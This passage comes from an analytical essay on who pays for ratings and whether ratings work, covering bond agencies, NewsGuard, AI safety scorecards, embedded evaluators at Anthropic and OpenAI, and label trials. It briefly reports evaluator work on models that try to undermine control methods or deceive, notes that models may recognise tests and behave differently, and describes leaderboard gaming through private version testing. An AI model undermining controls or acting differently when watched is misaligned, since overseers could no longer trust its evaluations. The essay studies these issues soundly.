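*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the years between those dates as a natural experiment. While S&P still charged investors, it rated bonds lower than Moody's rated the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came from bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where an agency would have the strongest reason to be generous.

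S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's, so it's unlikely that they rose only because the bonds had become safer. The rise doesn't by itself show which ratings were right, since S&P might have been too strict before. But if S&P was only correcting that strictness, it had no obvious reason to raise ratings mainly where the fees were higher.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that found similar patterns in more recent ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, staff who monitored existing ratings of complex debt judged it more accurately than the team closer to the sales side. A rater that must take money from rated parties might therefore rate more accurately if its reviewers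 had no role in sales, though rated parties could still take their business elsewhere.

This evidence supports NewsGuard's decision not to charge the outlets it rates. It is much weaker evidence about whether grants or subscriptions distort ratings, because neither lets an outlet choose whichever rater gives it a better score.

### NewsGuard and the AI companies

NewsGuard's independence is easier to question in AI, because it sells data to the industry whose products it tests. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that NewsGuard began offering its ratings to AI developers in February 2023. NewsGuard now says that "top AI companies" use its data. It also offers developers a catalogue of false claims, which they can use to stop chatbots from repeating them.

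A bad test result could help NewsGuard sell this data by showing a developer a problem that NewsGuard can help solve. But publishing the result with the developer's name could also annoy a potential customer. For the first year of its monthly chatbot tests, NewsGuard published only the average for all the chatbots. In mid-2025 it offered a version with names, but only to people who worked at AI companies, according to NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025).

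NewsGuard has given two reasons for withholding the chatbots' names. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* argues that every chatbot has the same weaknesses, so singling out the worst would distract from an industry-wide problem. When NewsGuard named the chatbots in September 2025, its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, said it had kept the results anonymous "to encourage collaboration with the platforms" (NewsGuard, 2025). He added that the stakes had become too high to keep them anonymous.

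Neither reason is dishonest, and developers may well fix problems faster if a tester approaches them privately. But the named results showed large differences between chatbots, which users would have wanted to know about earlier. Many news outlets share the same weaknesses too, yet NewsGuard gives each outlet its own score. There is no evidence that NewsGuard changed a chatbot's result to please a customer, but its choice of what to publish may have suited its customers better than its readers.

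In June 2026 NewsGuard also began competing with the companies it tests, when it launched a chatbot called NewsGuard AI that answers questions about the news using only the 12,000 or so sources NewsGuard rates as reliable. The launch announcement, NewsGuard (2026), contrasts it with leading AI models that spread false claims 35% of the time. NewsGuard had published the same figure for August 2025, when several of the models were older versions. It may have found the same rate again since then, but having a chatbot to sell gives it more reason to keep using an old number.

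Developers can now object that NewsGuard, a rival, chooses the questions and marks the answers. Researchers can check some of its work, because it gives them prompts and false claims on request. It warns that their results may differ, since chatbots change and new fact-checks appear. The fairest comparison would come from an outside group that put the same questions to NewsGuard AI and its competitors.

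The chatbot also ties NewsGuard's income to the outlets NewsGuard rates. Stelter reported for CNN that the chatbot shares revenue equally with the publishers it cites, and that NewsGuard describes it as the only chatbot that pays every publisher for its content. Some publishers will also promote it to their readers. A subscription costs $6 a month, or about $4 for readers who come through certain partners, and selected partners keep half of what those readers pay.

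Suppose a magazine brings in 10,000 subscribers at $4 a month. They would pay $480,000 a year, and the magazine would keep $240,000. Suppose NewsGuard then found that the magazine had started publishing false stories. Lowering the magazine's score below the threshold for reliable sources would remove it from the chatbot's answers and could end a profitable partnership, so NewsGuard would have a reason to give the magazine the benefit of the doubt.

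This differs somewhat from the issuer-pays model because publishers receive money rather than paying for their ratings. NewsGuard's criteria are public, so a very generous score might attract attention. Publishers also have a good case for being paid when a chatbot uses their reporting. But the company's old assurance that it doesn't charge publishers no longer covers every way it can profit from them.

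### Who pays for tests of AI models?

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows how a funder can gain more than influence. The research group Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 as a set of very hard, unpublished problems for testing AI models. It didn't disclose at first that OpenAI had paid for the work. The public found out in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than any earlier model.

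OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted in January 2025 that the group should have been more open, especially with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. He said Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch AI was preparing a separate set whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

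When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI had tested a different version, probably with more computing power, and the set of problems had since changed, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But the secrecy made an innocent explanation harder to believe. FrontierMath measures ability, but a safety benchmark would have the same problem if its funder could see the test in advance.

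Arena, formerly LMArena, takes money from developers more directly. Its best-known ranking comes from the public, who compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company in 2025, and started selling evaluations to developers and other businesses that September. Arena can't easily give a customer a better rank while the public casts the votes, but it decides which models take part, how often they appear and how many unreleased versions a developer may try out. Any of these decisions could help a large customer.

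MLCommons, which publishes the AILuminate safety grades, rates its own members. Google, Meta and Microsoft have all been members and have all had models graded. Each company would object to a test that obviously favoured a rival, which offers some protection against bias. Members have less reason to object to a test that is too easy for everyone, because none of them would lose from it. Industry membership also helps in practice, because the people who build these models know a lot about how they fail.

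Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents on films, games and apps, also rates the risks of AI products for children. It has worked with OpenAI since January 2024 on guidance for families and schools. In January 2026 the two merged their competing proposals for a California ballot measure on children's use of AI. A rater may be reluctant to publish a damaging review of its partner in a political campaign. But in November 2025, before they merged their proposals, Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT and three competing chatbots unsafe for teenagers who want support with their mental health.

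A donation doesn't always lead to a good grade either. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and its AI Safety Index gave his company xAI an F in 2026. The gift came long before xAI existed, so this is only weak evidence that the institute could resist pressure from a current donor.

METR has gone further than most in keeping developers' money out of its work. Its policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. It can easily afford this because it has other funders. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it still needs Anthropic's permission to see Anthropic's records, however much donors give.

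### Access instead of payment

Outside testers used to see new models mainly in short trials before release. OpenAI says it has arranged such tests since GPT-4, and that those for GPT-5 covered risks such as deception and hacking. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let some assessors work inside their companies.

Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also emphasised, but it can require them to remove sensitive information. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

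Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. One of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, also helps businesses adopt Claude under a partnership the two announced in December 2025. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it would lose business if customers decided that Claude was unsafe.

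OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on questions agreed in advance. They can publish their own findings, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

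The projects are fairly short. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods used to control them, according to the organisation's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research insisted on the right to disclose publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it was not allowed to examine.

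In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers think the actual programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise, but praises its choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced it to invite them.

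Delays and redactions can both be reasonable. An assessor who finds a security flaw should give the developer time to fix it before making it public. But developers replace their models so often that a report delayed by a few months may describe a model that few people still use.

Redactions can also remove much of the evidence. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

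That is much better than a veto, but readers have to trust METR. They can check a NewsGuard rating by looking up the articles it cites, but they can't see most of the best evidence for METR's conclusions. An assessor's independence therefore matters more when the evidence is secret.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic compares METR's team to bank examiners, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can end its examiners' access.

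Access can therefore influence an assessor even if the company doesn't pay it. Suppose an assessor with a four-month agreement finds that a company often ignores its own safety alarms. It could call this "a serious failure" or "an area for improvement", and both might be defensible. If it hopes for another four months of access, it has a reason to choose the milder wording even if the company doesn't ask it to. Staff who have shared an office with the company's engineers may also find the engineers' explanations more convincing than an outsider would. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests.

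Some assessors also have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. Apollo Research offers a product for monitoring AI systems, and Goodfire develops ways to understand how models work internally. AI developers are natural customers or partners for both.

METR's record so far is fairly reassuring. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left that out. A harder test would come if METR concluded that Anthropic should not release a profitable model.

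An assessor could protect itself by refusing access, but it would then have to rely on public documents and tests of released models, as most scorecards do now. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the most serious risks. A company may use a model internally long before release, and its safety may depend on procedures that outsiders can't observe. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the first two points are hard to dispute.

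Inside access also gives assessors kinds of evidence that no public document contains. According to METR, when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Such evidence doesn't always favour the company. For instance, an assessor would probably have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring without seeing the unpublished examples in METR's October 2026 review.

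## Do ratings change what people read, buy or use?

In survey experiments, ratings of news sources make people less willing to share false headlines, but in the main field trial they made no detectable difference to what people read. Ratings may have more effect when an advertiser, search engine or social network acts on them, because readers then don't have to notice the ratings themselves. The evidence for that is incomplete, and there is even less evidence about ratings of AI models.

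### The NewsGuard trial

Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested NewsGuard's browser extension on Americans during their everyday browsing. At the time, the extension still put small green or red shields beside links in search results and social media feeds.

The researchers ran two surveys between late May and the end of June 2020, and 3,337 people completed both. They also had browsing records for 968 participants. They first asked all participants if they were willing to install an extension, then offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install NewsGuard's. The extension showed its labels for three to four weeks, until NewsGuard began charging for it on 1 July.

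An automatic check found the extension running for 95% of the encouraged group at the start, and 80% passed both that check and another in the last week. (The researchers also report that only 57% of the encouraged people who stayed in the study installed it, and don't explain the difference.)

The main results come from an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone encouraged to install the extension, including those who ignored the request, with everyone in the other group. Looking only at people who installed it could mislead, because they had somewhat more education and digital skill than those who didn't and might have read different news anyway. But including people who never used the extension dilutes the estimate. If the labels improved users' news by 2 points on NewsGuard's scale and 80% of the group used them, the intent-to-treat effect would be 1.6 points.

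The encouraged group did not read measurably more reliable news or less unreliable news. On all five measures of news diet, the estimated effect was smaller than 0.08 standard deviations. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, so there was probably no large effect.

Trust in the media didn't change either. Participants also judged ten widely shared statements about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, six of them false. The labels had no measurable effect on belief in the false statements or the true ones.

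Of the people who installed the extension, 94% felt neutral or positive about it and 41% said they liked it. A rater that surveyed only its users could therefore get favorable answers even if its label had no effect.

### Most people had little to change

More than 65% of the participants with browsing records visited no unreliable sites in the two to three weeks before the trial. The news they read had an average score of 87.6, and only 1.5% of them had an average below 60.

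Even an effective label can't do much to improve the average rating of the news people read if they rarely visit low-rated sites. Someone who makes 3% of their news visits to sites with 40 points and the rest to sites with 90 has an average of 88.5. If the labels persuaded this person to replace half of their visits to the low-rated sites with visits to the high-rated ones, the average would rise to only 89.25.

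Participants may also have seen few labels. Aslett and colleagues couldn't observe what appeared on people's screens, but the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. The extension worked only on computers, so it couldn't affect what people read on their phones.

Among the tenth of participants with the poorest news diets, the labels raised the average score of the news people read by 5.4% while the labels were active, and by 8.6% in the two weeks after 1 July. For someone who started at 70 points, those gains would be about 4 and 6 points.

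One would most expect an effect in this group, but the finding is only suggestive. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and the group was a tenth of the 968 participants, or about 97 people, split between the two groups being compared. If researchers examine enough subgroups, some will show an effect by chance. The gain was also, oddly, larger after the labels had stopped working. The researchers suggest that people gradually learned which sites to avoid, which is possible, but chance could produce the same pattern. Older people, Republicans and people with weaker digital skills, who tend to see more unreliable news, showed no significant improvement.

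### Why survey experiments look better

*Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts* (Celadin, Capraro and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,627 Americans how likely they would be to share each of 24 published headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw the sources of half the headlines rated from one to five stars. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings by fact-checkers reduced willingness to share false headlines by 0.084, and ratings by laypeople by 0.042. Neither changed willingness to share true headlines.

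People who saw fact-checkers' stars on some headlines also became less willing to share false headlines that had no stars, by 0.064. Much of the effect may therefore have come from a reminder to think about reliability. This is encouraging for raters, who can't rate every source, because some researchers had worried that readers would assume unlabelled stories were true. The stars also gave people useful information, since they improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones about twice as much for rated headlines as for unrated ones.

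The experiment was an easy test, though, because all the false headlines came from sites known for fabricating or grossly distorting news, and all the true ones came from highly reliable sources. Anyone who followed the stars would have been right every time. Real outlets are less consistent. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out that plausible headlines from distrusted sites are often true, so a warning about the source could lead people to reject accurate news. They also found that displaying the publisher's name more prominently didn't affect how accurate people thought headlines were. This is consistent with the result for stars, because readers learn little from the name of a publisher they have never heard of.

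Low ratings may also matter more than high ones. According to the review *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, a 2019 experiment by Kim, Moravec and Dennis found that low source ratings made headlines less believable, while high ratings didn't make them more believable.

*Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* (Prike, Butler and Ecker, 2024) tested credibility scores on 415 people using a simulated social network. The scores made participants less likely to believe, like or share false posts. But participants also had their own scores, which usually fell when they shared something false. Some may simply have been protecting those scores, and readers of NewsGuard's labels have no such scores to protect.

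Survey and field results differ partly because half the headlines in a survey may be false, while most people in the NewsGuard trial rarely visited unreliable sites. Surveys also put the rating where participants will see it, whereas a small shield is easy to miss in a busy feed. Willingness to share a story is also a different outcome from reading it. It's easy to tell a researcher that you wouldn't share a story, and sharing a false one in public could be embarrassing, but you can read one without anyone knowing. So a label could work well when someone sees it beside a false story and still have almost no effect on the average person's reading.

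### Labels that backfire

The NewsGuard trial found no sign of a backlash, but other labels have had unintended effects. In 2020 Facebook began marking pages run by state-controlled media. *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling* combines two experiments with data from Facebook. The labels reduced engagement with Russian and Chinese pages when people noticed them, but they may have increased engagement with pages from countries that people liked, such as Canada.

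Facebook's label stated a fact and let readers decide whether that was good or bad. A label saying that a chatbot refuses many requests could have a similarly mixed effect, because it might reassure a parent but put off a novelist.

Advising people to check a story can also make them more likely to believe it when it is false. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of encouraging people to search online before judging recent news articles. In the first of five experiments, this made them 19% more likely to rate a false article as true. In a later experiment, people whose searches returned poor sources were more likely to believe false articles. The study didn't test source labels, but it suggests that a warning should explain what is wrong with a source rather than just tell readers to look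 into it.

### Social networks and search engines

An intermediary can use ratings without showing them to anyone. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this as one of five changes to people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US election. They chose 95 outlets that both NewsGuard and Ad Fontes Media rated as highly reliable. Over several months, they added posts from these outlets to the feeds of 1,444 people and compared them with 2,729 people whose feeds they left alone. The added posts made up at most 15% of the posts each person saw.

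The added news reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.044 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Across all five changes, the average reduction was 0.027 standard deviations, accompanied by a fall of about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale in the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one. The extra news was mainly meant to improve people's knowledge of current events, but it didn't measurably do so, and it made their reported experience of the platforms slightly worse.

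The trial can't show whether reliability caused the drop in hostility, because the researchers also balanced the outlets politically and matched the posts to each person's interests. The effect might have been different with reliable outlets that had a strong slant, or with balanced outlets that had low scores.

Search engines may have less room to improve. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, examined about 14 billion Bing results pages. Only about 1% of the pages linked to a site that NewsGuard considered unreliable. About 82% of the clicks on such sites came from people who had searched for the site by name, such as by typing "breitbart".

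Greene and colleagues conclude that moving unreliable sites further down the results would make little difference. This is plausible, because a search engine can hardly hide a site from someone who searches for it. But ranking may already have had an effect, because if Bing already ranks these sites low, few people will come across them by accident. Some of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which has an interest in showing that users reach bad sites through their own choices rather than its algorithm.

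### Advertising money

Advertisers could reduce the supply of unreliable news by refusing to fund it. Ahmad, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, studied advertising on 5,485 websites from 2019 to 2021. They used lists from NewsGuard, the Global Disinformation Index and earlier research to class 1,276 of the sites as publishers of misinformation. About three quarters of these carried advertising.

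Automated advertising seems to be an important reason companies' ads appear on misinformation sites. Among the 100 most active advertisers, 79.8% of those that used advertising platforms in a given week had ads on misinformation sites that week, compared with 7.74% of those that didn't. Companies that buy ads directly may be more careful in other ways too, but the link remained after the researchers accounted for industry and time.

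Many managers didn't know that their companies' ads appeared on misinformation sites. Of the 442 executives and managers surveyed, 20% thought their company had recently advertised on such sites. Among those who asked for a check and whose companies were in the data, about 81% of the companies had. Many companies might therefore use a list of unreliable sites if offered one, although people who ask for a check may care more than most.

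Companies may also have a commercial reason to act. In another experiment, Ahmad and colleagues let people choose a $25 gift card from one of six companies, then told some of them that their chosen company's ads had appeared on misinformation sites. About 17% of them switched to another card, compared with 4% of people who weren't told this. Those who switched gave up an average of 39% of the value they had placed on their first choice.

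Another group saw a ranking of all six companies by how often they advertised on such sites. Only about 12% of this group switched, perhaps because every company on the list had advertised there. But those who did switch were more likely to pick a company that did so less often. The AI Safety Index may have a similar problem. When no company gets better than a C+, customers may conclude that the companies are all much the same, even if they differ greatly.

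None of this shows how much income an outlet loses when advertisers act on its rating. Sites with poor records still receive a lot of advertising money. *Advertising Payments to News Websites That Publish Health Misinformation* estimates that advertisers paid $336 million to 11 such websites from 2021 to 2024. About a tenth came from government and health organisations, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers don't know how much of the sites' content was misinformation, but a public health agency would presumably rather not advertise beside any of it. In the United States, the FTC's settlements with advertising agencies now make it harder to use ratings to reduce these payments.

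### Labels and certificates for AI

No one appears to have published a field trial of whether safety or honesty labels change which chatbot people use. In the closest experiments, participants imagine using an AI system, and the results are not encouraging for scorecard makers.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited money and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group read about an AI adviser with no quality guarantee. A second read that a reliable agency had certified the AI adviser as unbiased, and a third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their preferences. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

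These assurances had almost no effect on how much people trusted the adviser or how much they invested. The median investment was higher with the mathematically proven adviser, but the paper reports this only as a descriptive difference. Trust changed much more after participants learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed.

People might likewise trust their own experience of a chatbot over its grade. That would be reasonable when judging how well it writes, but experience is a poor guide to honesty, because a user who believes a false answer may never find out it was false. Grades could be most useful for faults that users can't see, but users may also find grades on those faults the easiest to ignore.

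Tausch and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that found AI certification labels had no effect. One explanation is that a label can raise trust in a system people doubt, but adds little once they trust it. Seals on shopping websites have increased trust in some studies, which would fit this explanation if customers were nervous about unfamiliar shops. Many people already trust the well-known chatbots, so a good grade may help a new company more than it helps OpenAI or Google.

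People do say they want certificates. In surveys cited by Tausch and colleagues, about 71% of investors who had used an automated adviser called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. The interviews in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) were more mixed. One interviewee thought most people probably don't care about understanding an AI system properly. Others disagreed about whether users or a central body should do the certifying.

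In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would show outlet scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. The scores may help people decide whether to trust an answer, but they don't measure whether the chatbot reported the source accurately. People also have to install the extension and notice the scores.

Business buyers may be more likely than consumers to consult ratings, since one decision can affect thousands of employees and someone may have to justify it. Developers that sell mainly to businesses have higher transparency scores, but this doesn't show that ratings influence buyers, since those developers' customers may never have looked at a scorecard. The US government sets its own conditions for the language models it buys. Insurers have a more direct financial interest, because they pay when an insured system causes a loss. A grade would be useful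 to them only if it predicted claims, and a grade for a company's long-term safety plans might not.

AI agents could become intermediaries too, if people let them choose products. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that a higher product rating changed people's choices by about 5 percentage points. Agents were far more sensitive in tests of ratings, prices, product order and nudges, with some effects above 90 points. An agent choosing software for a company might therefore give a scorecard much more weight than a human buyer would, but it might follow a bad scorecard as readily as a good one.

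### How to test an AI label

A trial of AI labels should avoid the main weakness of the NewsGuard trial by recruiting people whose habits have room to improve. Researchers could recruit people who use a chatbot on a computer every week and whose usual chatbot has a poor honesty score. All of them would install the same browser extension, which would show each chatbot's honesty score to a random half and a neutral fact, such as the chatbot's release date, to the rest.

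The main outcome would be whether, eight weeks later, a participant sent most of their messages to a better-rated chatbot than the one they originally used. The extension could count messages without recording their content. As in the NewsGuard trial, the main analysis should include everyone, even those who removed the extension, as long as they agreed to report their usage in another way.

Suppose that 5% of the comparison group would switch to a better-rated chatbot anyway, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 7%. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of people they need in each group is:

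(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,200

If a fifth of the participants provided no final data, the researchers would have to start with about 5,500 people. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to recruit their 9,386 participants. At the same rates, researchers testing AI labels would have to contact about 150,000 people and spend about $235,000 on recruitment. The extension would miss conversations on phones, so the researchers should also ask participants which chatbots they use there.

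A trial with business buyers would need fewer participants, but it would reliably detect only larger effects. Researchers could randomly give a scorecard to half of the purchasing offices about to choose an AI supplier, then record which supplier each office chose. If 30% of offices would choose a highly rated supplier without the scorecard, about 420 offices would be enough to detect an increase to 43%, but the trial could easily miss a smaller increase.

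Switching helps people only if the better-rated chatbot serves them better. The consumer trial should therefore also give participants practical questions that chatbots often get wrong, such as whether two medicines are safe together, and record how many accept a false answer. A label might reduce that number even if nobody switched, by leading people to check their usual chatbot's answers.

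## Do the rated parties improve, or only learn to score well?

Ratings seem to lead some outlets and AI companies to publish more about themselves. There is much less evidence that ratings make news more accurate or AI models safer. Developers can also raise a model's score in several ways without improving the model.

In its lawsuit against the FTC, NewsGuard reports that more than 2,000 websites improved their "transparency or credibility practices" after engaging with it. That is about one in six of the 12,765 websites it has rated. But the figure combines small changes, such as naming an editor, with large ones, such as no longer publishing false stories.

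Disclosure is much easier to fix than accuracy. An outlet can name its owner, editors and writers and label its advertising within a few days, and those four criteria are worth 25 of NewsGuard's 100 points. A site that passed only the two criteria worth the most points would score 40. Fixing its disclosure could raise its score to 65, above NewsGuard's old threshold for reliable sites, without changing any stories. To stop publishing falsehoods, an outlet might have to hire editors, drop popular writers or lose readers who enjoy the stories. Most of the 2,000 improvements therefore probably involve disclosure. NewsGuard could settle the question by publishing a count for each criterion.

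Better disclosure is still worth having. A reader who learns that a mining company owns the local news site can read the site's stories about the mine more sceptically.

### Would the outlets have changed anyway?

If an editor adds the owner's name a week after a reviewer asks for it, the request is almost certainly the reason. Slower changes, such as a habit of publishing corrections, are harder to attribute, because a new editor or a threatened lawsuit could also cause them. If 10% of the rated sites would have improved something without NewsGuard, they would account for about 1,300 of the 2,000 that improved. A count of improvements also leaves out the sites that got worse.

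NewsGuard could test its influence on sites it hasn't yet rated. It could choose 1,000 of them, contact a random half and publish their ratings, and leave the rest alone for a year. People who didn't know which sites NewsGuard had contacted would check all 1,000 for disclosures and look for errors in randomly chosen articles. If the contacted sites named their owners more often than the others but made just as many errors, the ratings would have improved disclosure but not accuracy. Readers would have to wait longer for half of the ratings, so the trial would best suit small sites that NewsGuard wasn't going to reach soon.

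The Journalism Trust Initiative is mainly about disclosure, and its core objectives include getting outlets to reveal their ownership, funding and editorial policies. CIMA, which studies support for independent media, says that rating an outlet's processes instead of its articles lets raters assess it without interfering in editorial decisions. That is a good reason to rate processes, but a rater that doesn't judge articles can't tell whether they have become more accurate.

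Independent evidence about certified outlets seems scarce. The Alliance for Audited Media published an interview in which the head of the *Fort Worth Report*, a local news nonprofit, explained how certification had helped it. The alliance had carried out the audit, so both sides had a reason to speak well of the certification. The Trust Project's *Our News Sites and Services Transform their Integrity and Transparency* describes a similar programme and reports that the Brazilian outlet A Gazeta increased its digital revenue by 243% between 2019 and 2022. A Gazeta had adopted new editorial policies but had also improved its marketing, and higher revenue doesn't show that its reporting got better.

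The pollution audits in Gujarat show that rated parties can make real improvements, but the factories there faced fines and power cuts. A news site with a low score usually faces embarrassment and perhaps some lost advertising.

### AI companies from one edition to the next

The Future of Life Institute wants its AI Safety Index to create "reputational pressure" on companies, but the grades don't yet show that the pressure is working.

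| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |

Only Meta's grade rose, while four companies' fell. OpenAI's score may have dropped only slightly, because its new score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for a C+.

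Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He pointed out that more than half the companies now answer it, whereas few were interested at first. That progress seems to have stalled. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of the eight companies took part in the winter edition. Five of nine took part in the summer. xAI had answered before but didn't this time.

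The index had also changed, adding two indicators, on serious incidents and military use. Both are in the current harms domain, where a drop of one full letter lowers the overall score by only 0.17. If the institute rounded down in both editions, DeepSeek fell by at least 0.53, from 1.0 or more to 0.47. The new indicators could explain that fall only if they lowered DeepSeek's current harms grade by more than three full letters, which is implausible.

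The panel also changed. It had eight members in the winter edition, according to a news report preserved by the Longterm Wiki, and seven in the summer. One of the seven was new, so two people must have left. The Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a new summary of American state laws on AI and told them it wasn't a marking scheme, but reading it may still have raised their expectations.

The institute could largely separate these causes without revealing anyone's grades. Five of the six domains kept the same indicators, and six reviewers stayed. For each of those five domains, the institute could publish the average change in grade among reviewers who graded it both times. If those grades fell on average, that would be better evidence that companies had got worse, though reviewers can also become stricter.

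Changes in scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index are harder to interpret, because its team rewrote the questions for 2025. Rescoring the 2024 evidence with the 2025 questions would make the two years easier to compare. Still, a company that discloses more in order to score better on this index is doing what the index is meant to encourage. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for example, Google gets a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. Website owners can use that information regardless of why Google published it.

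### Longer documents and weaker promises

Meta seems to have changed its practices. It published a more detailed safety framework and tested its models more, and the reviewers gave it credit for both. But the Future of Life Institute observes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The companies may therefore have been preparing for regulators rather than responding to reviewers.

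The frameworks became more detailed, but the promises to pause development became weaker. Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Reviewers found that OpenAI had also allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.

A company could reasonably argue that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals. But people who rely on the old promise have still lost something, and they can't learn that from how detailed a framework is. The more demanding practices have hardly spread either. No company ran controlled trials to test whether its flagship model helps people cause harm, and few frameworks set numerical limits, a weakness that reviewers had noted in earlier editions.

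The index also gives companies credit for signing voluntary pledges, which they can do without keeping them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risks. Fortune (2025) reported that Google later released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish this information. Google DeepMind replied that it had tested the model before release. That may be true, but people outside the company couldn't check the results. Google has since published a long safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, so its disclosure may have improved.

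The institute's website suggests ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort", but some of the suggestions would take more than that. DeepSeek could write a safety framework in a few weeks, whereas OpenAI's leaders would have to give up their power to overrule the company's safety advisory group. If companies follow only the easy suggestions, their grades will improve faster than their safety does.

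Some companies also reject the standard itself. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. Someone who accepts that argument wouldn't expect Mistral to change much because of its grade.

### Publishing the best of many results

A developer that can test many versions of a model in private can publish the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this happening on Arena, which ranks models by public votes. Meta tested 27 private versions there shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in early 2025. The paper's conference version adds that the developer with 27 versions made one model public, which ranked second.

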